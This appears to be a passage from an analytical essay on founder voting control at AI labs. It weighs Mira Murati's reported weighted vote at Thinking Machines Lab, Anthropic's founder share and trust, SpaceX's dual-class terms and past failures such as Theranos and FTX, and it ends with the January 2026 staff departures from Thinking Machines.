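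Other research separates the effect of the founder's presence from the effect of the founder's extra votes. Goshen and Hamdani cite Villalonga and Amit, who found that family ownership created value for all shareholders only when the founder still served as chief executive, or as chairman with a hired chief executive. They also cite a 2002 study by Claessens and colleagues, in which companies were worth more when their controlling shareholders owned more of the shares, but worth less the more those shareholders' votes exceeded their ownership. An investor could reasonably want Murati to run the lab and still object to her having 100 votes per share.

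### Why a lab fits none of these samples

The rounds Ewens and colleagues studied averaged $7.3 million, and Thinking Machines raised about 270 times as much. They excluded rounds above $100 million, so their sample could not have included a deal like Murati's. The dual-class companies were publicly traded, so investors could study their published accounts and usually a product. None of the studies examined a founder whose board vote grows with the number of other directors.

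The studies also measured the wrong kind of success for this argument. The standard that Ewens and colleagues used would treat a lab that raised $2 billion and sold for $4 billion the same as a lab that reached a value of $180 billion, but the case for founder control rests on the difference between those outcomes. Wasserman's average valuations are not much better, because founder control could lower the value of most companies and still raise the chance of a rare, enormous success.

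Even an ideal experiment would need far more labs than exist. Suppose researchers could assign founder control at random and wanted to detect an increase in the chance of a huge success from 5 percent to 5.83 percent. With the usual 5 percent significance level and the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, they would need more than 11,000 labs with founder control and as many without it. Radical Ventures counted a little over 40 research-led labs.

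A comparison of those labs in a few years would probably make founder control look better than it is. Investors give the strongest voting rights to the founders they expect to do best, so those founders' labs would tend to do better even if their votes made no difference. A lab that ran short of money might also have to give investors control in exchange for a rescue, and a simple comparison would then count its failure against investor control. The most sought-after AI founders can raise billions and keep control, so the bias could easily be the opposite of the one in Wasserman's startups, where growth may have made founder control look worse than it was.

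## The view that founder control protects a lab's mission

Founders sometimes defend voting control as a way to forgo profit when the mission requires it. A company building powerful AI may have to make decisions that cost its shareholders a lot of money, and the shareholders may object. A founder whom nobody can outvote could delay the release of a model she considered dangerous, refuse to sell the lab to a buyer she distrusted, or spend heavily on safety research.

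Ilya Sutskever came close to making this case when he and two co-founders announced Safe Superintelligence. They wrote that its business model would keep safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". They were referring to having no products to sell, not to votes. Sutskever may also want voting control for the same reason, and Murati may have sought her weighted vote for the sake of safety, but both are inferences.

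The evidence about Anthropic is more direct. Two people familiar with its plans told The Information that extra votes would help insulate its founders from outside shareholder pressure. The votes would protect the founders from pressure to release a model early, but they would work equally well against complaints about wasteful spending or a poor acquisition.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI had tried to put a mission ahead of investors without giving its chief executive control. In 2023 a nonprofit governed the company, and no investor had a seat on its board. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held two of the six seats. On November 17, the other four directors, Sutskever and the outsiders Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, dismissed Altman. They accused him of not being "consistently candid" with the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an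 AI Company?*). The decision surprised Microsoft and the other investors, according to The Information.

The directors made Murati interim chief executive. She supported Altman's return, and two days later they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, including Murati and even Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.

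Later testimony showed that Murati had also contributed to the case against Altman. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors. In it, he accused Altman of lying and setting executives against one another, and he testified that most of its screenshots came from Murati. At trial, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury ruled against Musk in May 2026.

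Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the new board. Altman gave up his seat as part of the compromise, though he regained it in March 2024. Investors still did not expect seats. The Information took this as a sign that the new board would put safety ahead of returns.

It is unclear how much safety concerns contributed to Altman's dismissal. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, while Fortune says safety was reportedly part of the reason. The crisis is therefore weak evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous release. It shows the limits of formal power much more clearly, because the directors had the votes to dismiss Altman and no investor could outvote them, but they could not keep the company together without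 him.

### Two opposite lessons

One lesson of Altman's dismissal from OpenAI is that founders need protection from their boards. With the weighted vote reported at Thinking Machines, Altman would have had six of the eleven votes on OpenAI's board, and the four directors who dismissed him could not have done so. Murati saw the dismissal more closely than almost anyone, and her own voting terms may be a response to it. But that is only an inference from the order of events, and her experience could also have taught her something else. She had given Sutskever material that he thought justified removing Altman. On the reported terms, a worried executive at her own lab could give the directors similar material, but they could not act on it unless she agreed.

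The opposite lesson is that boards need protection from both founders and investors. OpenAI's directors gave way to employees and investors who stood to lose a great deal of money if the company fell apart. Giving the chief executive more votes would have taken away the one power the directors had, rather than helping them resist that pressure. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring followed this lesson, at least on paper, by letting the nonprofit foundation appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

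Sasha Orloff, a co-founder of the AI accounting startup Puzzle, worried about the crisis but, unlike some other founders, did not ask for more control. Orloff shared a two-person board with an investor. The Information reported that after the crisis they sped up plans to add a third director, whom Orloff would nominate and the investor would approve.

The legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter are sceptical of giving an independent body the power to override investors. According to Fortune's article on their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, only three for-profit companies have ever tried it. The article says one attempt failed spectacularly and another, OpenAI's, had already broken down once. The third company is Anthropic, which has since added founder voting control to that arrangement.

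### Anthropic's founder share and its trust

Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing on October 26, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the rights of each class of common stock, and the third amendment, filed on November 17, kept the same division of power.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
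| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Shareholders decide most matters by the general vote, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders' share always carries 50.1 percent of that vote, however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues. The company warns public investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders.

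Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan share this power, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) notes that the group leaves out Mann, whom the company still considers a co-founder.

A majority of the founders still in the group decides how to cast the share's votes, so four of the seven can control them at first, and two could if only three remained. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A majority decides. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

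The founders can also keep control while owning very little of the company. Each owned about 240 million Class A shares, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98 percent of them and still have a say in the controlling vote. If all seven did so, they would together own about 0.2 percent of Anthropic.

On the mission view, such a small stake can be an advantage. If delaying a model cost shareholders $10 billion, founders who together held 0.2 percent of the company would lose only $20 million, so they would have less financial reason to release it. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, which would weaken that incentive somewhat. Goshen and Hamdani would see a danger in such a small stake, because founders would bear little of the cost of their mistakes.

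The founders' votes do not give them a majority of the board. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. Before the listing, holders of common stock filled two seats and holders of preferred stock filled one. Investors thus lost their reserved seat, and the founders could fill three seats instead of two.

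Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. There are five positions, one of them vacant when the company filed its final prospectus. The four trustees were:

- Neil Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

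Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

A majority of seats gives the trust control only if it fills them. In early October 2026 one of its four seats was empty, which left three directors it had chosen and three it had not. The LessWrong user loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the two groups had disagreed, he could have decided the matter, even though the trust nominally controlled the board.

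Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. After OpenAI's staff sided heavily with Altman, it would be risky to assume that employees would protect a trust from a popular founder.

### What took effect and the reasons given

Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company was to issue the founders' share immediately before completing the offering. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the offering had closed. Zinner's account of the final prospectus gives the same 50.1 percent and the same split of board seats, so the arrangement investors read about in the filings is now in force.

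Anthropic says on the cover of its prospectus that its legal form is consistent with its commitment to AI safety. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh against profit, though outsiders have little power to enforce that duty. Anthropic also says there that the trust is meant to help it balance its goals responsibly, but it describes the founders' share without linking it to either purpose. The Information reported that the reason for the founders' share was insulation from shareholder pressure. That is consistent with protecting the mission, but founders of ordinary software companies want the same insulation.

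The trust and the founders' votes work best together when someone wants to buy Anthropic. A merger normally needs approval from both the board and the shareholders, so the trust's directors and the founders could each block it. Releasing a model has no such double check. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such questions.

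### Why a veto might protect a mission better

Supporters of founder control usually have in mind decisions that are mostly refusals. A founder needs a veto rather than a majority to refuse a sale. To hold back a model, she also needs some protection against dismissal, since the board could otherwise replace her with someone willing to release it. Only setting the safety budget clearly requires the power to overrule everyone else. Murati's reported vote goes much further, because it also lets her release a model or cut the safety budget when every other director objects.

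A lab could give the founder and the other directors each the power to stop a release. Suppose, for illustration, that each side would recognise and stop 70 percent of dangerous releases. If the founder decides alone, 30 percent go ahead. If either side can stop a release and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9 percent do (0.3 × 0.3). In practice, both sides would rely on much of the same information, so the true figure would be between 9 and 30 percent. They would also block more harmless releases, which is a real disadvantage for a company that competes on speed.

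A founder who is much wiser than her board might reasonably object to such a veto, because the directors could use it to block good decisions. But the argument that her control protects the mission then depends on her judgement, which voting rights do not improve.

### When the founder leaves or changes her mind

Voting control also may not pass to someone who shares the founder's aims. If Murati's weighted vote belongs to the chief executive, her successor would inherit it, whatever their views on safety. If it belongs to her personally, the vote and the protection it provides would end when she left the board.

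Anthropic has planned for this more carefully. The founders' share eventually lapses, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after that. The same problem then applies to the trustees, who choose their own successors, so a few appointments could gradually change what the trust stands for. Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but Mowshowitz thinks the current group looks focused on good governance in general rather than on AI safety. Frazier called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

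The founder's own views can change too. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development under certain conditions. It replaced the commitment with a roadmap of nonbinding goals, regular risk reports and outside review in some cases, according to the newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. It raised $30 billion the same month. The founders did not yet have their extra votes, so this did not test the new share structure. But they already led the company, and it dropped the commitment despite their belief in its mission.

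Anthropic's leaders could answer that pausing alone would only let less careful rivals overtake them. In Mowshowitz's similar reading of the October filing, the company will slow down only if the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. If the leaders are right about their rivals, extra votes will not help them much, because the votes protect founders from shareholders, while the pressure to move quickly comes largely from competitors.

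Contracts add to that pressure, because a lab that runs out of money cannot delay a release for long, however many votes its founder has. Amazon and Google together own 28 percent of Anthropic's stock and have no general vote, but suppliers have contractual rights over financing and unpaid rent. Zinner puts the company's commitments, nearly all for computing, at roughly $900 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from its listing would cover payments at that rate for about twenty months, so it could afford to hold a model back for a while. Thinking Machines was still seeking several billion dollars that September and would have had far less time.

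### Why investors would accept a mission that costs them money

The mission argument gives founders a reason to ask for control, but not an obvious reason for investors to grant it. Some investors may share the mission, or believe a careful lab will be worth more in the long run because customers and governments will trust it. Others may accept founder control because they doubt the founder will ever give up much profit for the mission.

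Anthropic's listing shows that founder control did not put off many investors. On November 17 the company planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold 980 million at $83, plus 147 million under an option for the underwriters, the banks that managed the sale. Buyers could read in the prospectus that they would have no control and that directors had to weigh other interests against theirs.

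Many buyers may have believed they were investing in a fast-growing business whose founders would rarely have to choose between safety and profit, so their willingness to pay doesn't show that they wanted the founders to sacrifice profit. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic tried in its filing to seem as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

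Murati's investors had even less evidence to rely on. If they expected her to use her vote to turn down large profits, they should have wanted a lower price, unless they cared about the mission themselves. They reportedly valued the lab at $10 billion before their investment, which suggests that most of them thought she was unlikely to turn down such profits or did not think about it much.

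## The view that investors gave up a check that was needed

Critics of founder control can object that Murati might make a serious mistake and that, on the reported terms, nobody on the board could stop her. This objection doesn't assume that she has bad motives or poor judgement. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that the weighted vote "invalidates the core function of the board", which in his view is to govern major corporate decisions.

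### What the other directors lose

Directors who lose every vote can still ask questions, and Delaware law lets them inspect the company's books for a purpose related to their role, but it is harder for them to act on what they find. If an employee told a director that the lab had misled investors about a research result, an ordinary board could hire outside lawyers to investigate the chief executive, suspend her while they worked, and dismiss her if the allegation proved true. On the reported terms, Murati could vote down each of these steps.

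On many startup boards, an independent director holds the deciding vote, which Malenko interprets as a promise by founders and investors to settle their disagreements fairly. She adds that these disagreements are mild in boom years and matter most when valuations are low and investors struggle to sell their shares. Murati's investors agreed to her terms during a boom, when the power to overrule her probably seemed least valuable. The terms will still apply in a slump unless they are renegotiated.

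### Control that outlasts the reasons for it

Even an investor who trusts a founder today may not want her in control in twenty years. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, argue that the benefits of founder control tend to shrink with time while the drawbacks grow. The best person to lead a young company may be the wrong one after its market changes. Founders also tend to sell shares as they get older, so they bear less of the financial losses from their mistakes.

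Their main example is Viacom, the media company that Sumner Redstone controlled through a dual-class structure adopted in 1990. By 2016 he was 93, and a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer speak coherently. Public investors owned about 90 percent of the equity and had no say in the dispute. A settlement left Redstone in control without any ruling on whether he was mentally competent. Snap's founders were 26 and 28 when it listed, so control for life could last fifty years or more.

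Bebchuk and Kastiel also explain why founders keep control that has become harmful. A founder who gives up control loses everything she personally valued about it, but shares the gain with every other shareholder. If she owns a fraction *a* of the company, values control at *B*, and would raise the company's value by *G* by giving it up, she is better off doing so only if *aG* is greater than *B*. Suppose control is worth $150 million to her. If she owns 10 percent, she will keep it unless giving it up would add more than $1.5 billion to the company's value. If she owns 1 percent, roughly the smallest stake that can secure a majority with 100-vote shares, the figure is $15 billion.

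Their remedy is a sunset clause, which ends the founder's extra votes after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend them. They were writing about listed companies, whose founders rarely need investors' permission once they have sold shares to the public. A private lab that keeps raising money gives investors more chances to renegotiate. But a founder who wins control at the first round has less of a record to justify it, so a lab's investors have at least as much reason to want an expiry date.

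### Other people's money

Venture investors might accept such terms too readily because they invest mostly other people's money. Pension funds, university endowments and similar institutions supply nearly all of a typical venture fund's capital, and the fund's managers decide how to invest it.

In a $1 billion fund on common terms, the managers supply 1 percent of the capital, charge 2 percent a year in fees and keep 20 percent of the fund's profits. Suppose they put $50 million, the reported minimum for Thinking Machines, into a lab. If it returns ten times that, the profit is $450 million and their share is up to $90 million. If it fails, they lose $500,000 of their own money. They also lose about $10 million of their profit share, but only if the rest of the fund does well. Either way, they collect about $20 million a year in fees. A power that mainly limits losses, such as the power to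 stop a lab's spending, is therefore worth less to them than to the institutions that invest in the fund.

Some evidence supports this account. The economists Andrew Metrick and Ayako Yasuda studied 238 private equity funds, including venture funds, in 2010 and estimated that about two thirds of managers' expected revenue did not depend on performance. Paul Gompers found in 1996 that young venture firms took companies public earlier than established firms did, and at lower prices relative to the companies' later market value. He concluded that the young firms gave up some of their investors' returns to build a reputation and raise their next fund. A stake in a famous AI lab could serve the same purpose, though Andreessen Horowitz needed that help much less than the young firms Gompers described.

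The best-known complaint from a fund investor came from the Kauffman Foundation, an American charity, which in 2012 reviewed its investments in about 100 venture funds. After fees, 62 of them had failed to beat the stock market. The foundation blamed fees that rewarded managers for raising large funds, and institutions like itself for accepting those fees. Its report shows that managers' interests can differ from their investors', but it doesn't show that managers give away too much control, because it concerned fees and returns.

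When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the venture firm Sequoia told its investors that one of its funds had lost its whole $150 million stake in FTX but had about $7.5 billion in gains. The loss was about 2 percent of those gains. A fund that can absorb such a failure has little financial reason to lose a promising deal by insisting on a board seat.

This cannot fully explain the Thinking Machines terms. The round included Jane Street, which trades mainly with its own money, and Nvidia, AMD and Cisco, which invested as companies, without a venture manager's fees or share of profits.

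### Theranos, Uber, WeWork and FTX

Critics of founder control often cite four startups that went badly wrong. Investors' formal powers, and how they used them, differed greatly from one startup to the next.

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, which claimed to run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. The Information reported that insiders' shares carried 100 votes each, according to an analysis by the research firm PitchBook. The same number has been reported at Thinking Machines. The Information suggested that this might insulate Holmes from investors as doubts about the technology grew. In 2008, directors had decided to replace her as chief executive, but she talked them out of it, according to *Bad Blood*, the journalist John Carreyrou's 2018 book on the company. She obtained the 100-vote shares about five years later, and Theranos then raised most of its money from investors who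 had no power to remove her.

Some of those investors also chose not to look closely. Lisa Peterson, who handled a $100 million investment for the DeVos family, testified at Holmes's fraud trial that her firm had worried about losing its invitation to invest if it checked too much. Holmes kept voting control until 2018, when she gave it up in a settlement with the US securities regulator. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors. Theranos had both problems, since its directors failed to use the power they had in 2008, and nobody could outvote Holmes by the time the fraud became public.

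At Uber, investors helped create the founder control that they later fought. In 2016 they agreed to let Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, fill three new board seats. After a series of scandals, including complaints of sexual harassment, five large investors demanded his resignation in June 2017. The New York Times put their share of the votes at about 40 percent, so they could not have forced him out on their own, but he resigned within a day. Benchmark, one of the five, then sued him over the three seats, alleging that he had hidden serious problems when it approved them. That autumn the board agreed to end super-voting shares as part of an investment by the Japanese technology group SoftBank that closed in January 2018. The Uber case supports the reply that investors can regain control later, but these investors acted only after the harm to employees had become public.

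WeWork, which rented out shared offices, had directors from both Benchmark and SoftBank, but its founder, Adam Neumann, had enough votes to remove them. SoftBank could have refused to keep funding the company, but it became the largest backer. In August 2019, the public filing for WeWork's stock market listing revealed shares with 20 votes each, and potential buyers balked at the business and its governance. Neumann resigned in September and gave up his voting majority. In November, Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, said he had turned a blind eye to Neumann's faults, especially in governance.

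SoftBank then agreed to a package for Neumann worth up to $1.7 billion, including payment for some of his shares, although the two sides later fought over it and he received less. Bebchuk and Kastiel describe this problem: founders with control must gain from giving it up, so investors may have to pay them. WeWork is good evidence that founder control makes a mistake expensive to correct, and equally good evidence that investors failed to use their strongest power, which was to stop sending money.

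FTX, which had a one-person board, is the clearest case of investors never obtaining a check. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was convicted in 2023 of stealing billions of dollars from customers. John Ray, who took over in bankruptcy, reported that the group had no accurate list of its bank accounts. An independent director might not have uncovered a deliberate fraud, but a functioning board would probably have asked for such a list.

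No report accuses Murati of fraud, and four notorious failures cannot show how often founder control leads to harm. Google and Facebook also gave their founders control, and their early investors did extremely well. But the four cases do suggest that formal power is of little use to investors who don't want to exercise it. At Thinking Machines, the weighted vote would matter only if investors became unhappy with Murati while the lab still had money in the bank.

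### The objections to SpaceX's terms

In 2026 the argument moved to the stock market, where companies have to publish their terms. Unequal votes were already common there. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, found them at about 35 percent of US listings in 2025, up from about 10 percent in 2000. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI that February, went further than most. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), dated June 3, set out these terms:

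- Class B shares carry ten votes each and Class A shares one. Musk would have about 82.4 percent of all votes after the offering.
- Class B holders alone elect 51 percent of the directors, rounded up, for as long as any Class B share exists. On a nine-person board, that is five.
- Only a vote of the Class B shares, more than 90 percent of which belong to Musk, can remove him as a director, chairman or chief executive.
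- As a "controlled company", SpaceX can do without a majority of independent directors.

As with Murati's weighted vote, nobody can weaken the rule on electing directors by enlarging the board. Musk's power under the rule also depends very little on how much of the company he owns. Class B shares normally become ordinary Class A shares when their holder sells them. Based on the figures in the prospectus, Musk could sell nine tenths of his Class B shares and still choose most of the board with the rest.

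SpaceX also made it harder for shareholders to go to court. Its bylaws send most disputes to a Texas business court or to binding arbitration and bar class actions. A shareholder must own 3 percent of the shares to sue directors on the company's behalf. Tully (2026) valued that stake at about $45 billion in *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company*. Under Texas law, directors and officers are generally liable only for fraud, intentional misconduct, knowing violations of law or acts beyond the company's powers, according to Ervine (2026) in *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes ‘Moonshot’ Literal*. Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder usually rely on lawsuits, so these limits matter more at SpaceX than they would at a company with equal voting rights.

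In *Letter to SpaceX re: IPO*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026), three officials responsible for public pensions in New York and California, asked SpaceX to give shares equal votes or end the extra votes within seven years. They wrote before the terms were public and relied on press reports. They also complained that SpaceX had bought xAI, another company Musk controlled, without the independent review such deals ordinarily receive. After the filing, the Council of Institutional Investors made similar requests on behalf of large pension funds and endowments in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), and noted that the extra votes had no expiry date. The council acknowledged that founder-led companies can create substantial value, but objected that buyers of ordinary shares would have little ability to hold the board to account.

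*The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026), by the campaign group Open MIC, blamed founder control at social media companies for real-world harm as well as poor returns, and said AI was too consequential to leave to a few "founder kings". MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026) gives some support to the claim about returns. It found that large listings with unequal votes trailed the market by more than those with equal votes, though it did not claim to prove the cause. The claim about harm is harder to test, because social media companies' shareholders would not necessarily have asked for safer products if they had had equal votes.

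Open MIC urged investors to act while companies were still writing their terms, when investors had the most leverage, but that leverage proved small. Tully found that the filing that followed the three pension officials' letter contained every provision they had criticised, and SpaceX listed in June. Joseph Lucoski, a securities lawyer, told Tully that such terms would normally meet a lot of resistance, but that this time everyone was "vying to get a part of it". Anthropic's founders got their extra votes a few months later. If institutions with trillions of dollars could not change terms they had publicly opposed, a fund investing $50 million in Murati's first round had little hope of changing hers.

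### Who agreed to the terms

Defenders of the Thinking Machines deal can reply that nobody forced the investors to accept it. The investors were professionals, and Palazzolo and Mascarenhas report in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* that Murati told potential investors about the board vote before they committed. Some funds declined, so refusal was possible. Investors who decided that the chance of an enormous return was worth the loss of control have little reason to complain if the bet fails.

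This is a good answer for investors who chose the deal with their own money. It is weaker for the institutions behind venture funds, which agreed to a manager's general strategy and probably never saw these terms. Some later shareholders may not choose at all. Levine and colleagues explain that public pension funds hold much of their money in funds that copy a stock market index. Once a company as large as SpaceX joins the index, it becomes what they call "an unavoidable holding". If Thinking Machines ever listed at that size with its reported terms intact, people saving for retirement could become its shareholders in the same way.

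Investors can also try to change the terms in later rounds, as they did at Uber. But a lab that has just raised $2 billion may not need more money for a year or two, and much can go wrong in that time. FTX went from apparent health to bankruptcy in about a week, which left Bankman-Fried's investors no time to renegotiate.

Employees have less protection than investors. They usually hold common stock or options, which rank behind the investors' preferred stock, and most take no part in the negotiations. WeWork cut about 2,400 jobs two months after Neumann resigned, and many employees' options had become worthless. The best AI researchers can protect themselves by moving to a rival, but an office manager or a junior engineer may have fewer offers, and leaving does not restore the value of worthless shares.

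Founder control also affects people who never agreed to it. In 2016, Theranos withdrew two years of results from its own testing machines, after patients and doctors had relied on those results. At FTX, the missing money belonged to customers. Popular AI argues that Anthropic's users depend on the company's decisions about safety and acceptable use but can't change them by buying shares or paying for a subscription. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that founders and their backers will steer AI while everyone else has little say.

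That last complaint is about investors as well as founders. An investor's veto benefits the public only when the investor and the public want the same thing. Investors and customers both wanted an honest account of FTX's money, but they may disagree about whether a lab should release a profitable but risky model. Broughman and Wansley warn that the risks venture investors encourage can fall on third parties. Restoring the investors' majority at Thinking Machines would therefore protect the public better against fraud than against a dangerous product.

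## What founder control decided at Thinking Machines Lab after the round

After the round, co-founders left Thinking Machines, senior staff disagreed with Murati about strategy, and investors balked at the valuation she wanted. These were more ordinary problems than fraud or a dangerous product. If the final deal kept the terms reported in May 2025, she could outvote the rest of the board throughout this period.

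### Meta fails to buy the lab and hires a co-founder

Andrew Tulloch, one of the six co-founders, left for Meta in October 2025, three months after the round closed. Mark Zuckerberg had approached Murati earlier that year about buying the whole company, but the talks did not get far, according to *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people* (2026), an article in journalist Alex Heath's newsletter, Sources. Kahn and Goldman write that Meta was also offering AI researchers pay packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Meta could hire Tulloch without Murati's agreement, which it would have needed to buy the lab.

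Murati may not have needed her weighted vote to turn Zuckerberg away. Any chief executive can let early talks lapse unless the board tells her to pursue them, and nobody has reported that a director wanted to pursue these. Sources dates the approach only to "earlier in 2025", so it could have come before the new investors had any say. The vote would have mattered if Meta had made a firm offer and the other directors had wanted to accept it.

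### The meeting of January 12, 2026

By the winter, some of Murati's colleagues wanted a deal. The fullest account of what followed is *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*, a news article that the business-services site Infinity Compliance reposted. On January 12, Sam Schoenholz, a leading researcher, asked Murati to join a meeting with him and two co-founders, Luke Metz and chief technology officer Barret Zoph. All four had worked together at OpenAI.

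The three men had become deeply unhappy with the lab's direction, according to the article. The lab was behind its rivals in releasing products and was struggling to raise money. They had urged Murati to make a deal with another company. Meta had discussed buying the lab, and Murati had built closer ties with Anthropic's chief executive, but no deal had followed.

Zoph and the two others also argued that he should have more power over decisions, according to The Independent (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Murati responded by asking why he had not been doing his job in recent months.

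A person quoted in Wired's *Inside OpenAI’s Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* described a long-running "misalignment on what the company wanted to build", covering its products, technology and future. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the lab's staff gave Kahn and Goldman a milder account, saying that unclear product plans had frustrated people but that the lab had recently resolved the problem. Both sources are anonymous, and it is unclear from their accounts how deep the disagreement went.

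At most startups, senior staff who cannot persuade the chief executive can appeal to directors, who have the power to overrule or replace her. Sutskever did that at OpenAI in 2023, partly with material from Murati. Under the reported terms, the directors of Thinking Machines could have advised Murati to compromise with Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, but they could not have forced her to. If she refused, the three men could only accept her decision or leave.

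### The dismissal of Barret Zoph

Murati dismissed Zoph on Wednesday, January 14. The two companies gave different accounts of the reason:

- Murati told staff that the cause was "unethical conduct", a person with knowledge of the matter told The Information. A later report from the same outlet, which The Decoder summarises, has her citing poor performance and conversations with competitors.
- Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told her own staff that Zoph had informed Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati fired him two days later. Simo added that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns about him.

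Wired also reported an allegation that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors, but said it could not verify this with him (quoted in Siegler, 2026). Zoph, OpenAI and Thinking Machines did not comment on the record to Kahn and Goldman.

Both companies' accounts are consistent with Zoph having discussed a move before he lost his job. Simo said publicly that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026), and the article that Infinity Compliance reposted dates Zoph's talks with Sam Altman to October. The companies disagree about whether he did anything wrong. Each had an interest in its own version, since Thinking Machines would rather be seen to have dismissed an executive than to have lost one, and OpenAI had just hired him.

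In every account, Murati made the decision. Neither Kahn and Goldman nor The Information mentions a board meeting or a vote. Several investors told The Information that night that they had been "caught completely off-guard", and The Decoder relays that some were "rattled". Neither outlet describes a stronger response from an investor.

Murati might have dismissed Zoph even with only one vote out of five. Chief executives often dismiss the people who report to them without asking the board first, so the dismissal is limited evidence of her special power. An ordinary board could then have investigated the dismissal, reinstated Zoph or replaced Murati. With her weighted vote, she could have defeated all three proposals, so the investors who were surprised on Wednesday had little to gain by calling a meeting on Thursday.

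### Departures that no vote could prevent

Murati announced Zoph's dismissal at a company-wide meeting. During the meeting, Metz and Schoenholz resigned by Slack message, which reportedly surprised her. About an hour after Murati posted publicly about Zoph, OpenAI announced that it had hired all three men. Two more researchers left on Thursday. The article reposted by Infinity Compliance says that about nine more of the lab's roughly 100 employees had joined OpenAI or received offers from it.

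Even if all nine of them had left, the lab would have lost about an eighth of its staff that month. Sources compared the episode to Altman's dismissal in 2023. The OpenAI staff's threat to leave worked because almost all of them joined it and the directors could reverse their decision. At Thinking Machines, only a small minority of the staff objected, and only the person who had made the decision could reverse it.

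Most of the reasons Kahn and Goldman give for the departures are unrelated to voting control. The former OpenAI researcher told them people were leaving mainly for money, because OpenAI was offering "insane packages". Large companies can pay cash, or shares employees can sell within months, while a young lab offers stock that may never be worth anything. New labs may also struggle to get enough chips for their researchers.

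Murati had herself benefited from how easily researchers move between labs. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* reports that about 20 of the lab's first 30 recruits came from OpenAI, and quotes a former OpenAI employee who complained that people who liked research were "being forced to do product". A year later Zoph returned to OpenAI to work for Simo, its head of products, with Metz and Schoenholz reporting to him. Kahn and Goldman think this may mean the three wanted to build more products than Thinking Machines had let them.

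If that is right, founder control may have contributed to the departures. A co-founder who thinks the strategy is wrong has more reason to stay if he has some chance of changing it. Wasserman argued that founders must often give up control to attract good people, and Zoph's reported request for more authority is consistent with that. But someone who already had an attractive offer from OpenAI might have left no matter what Murati conceded.

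Murati was at least able to fill the vacant job the same week, naming Soumith Chintala chief technology officer. He had joined in November and is one of the creators of PyTorch, a widely used software library for building AI models.

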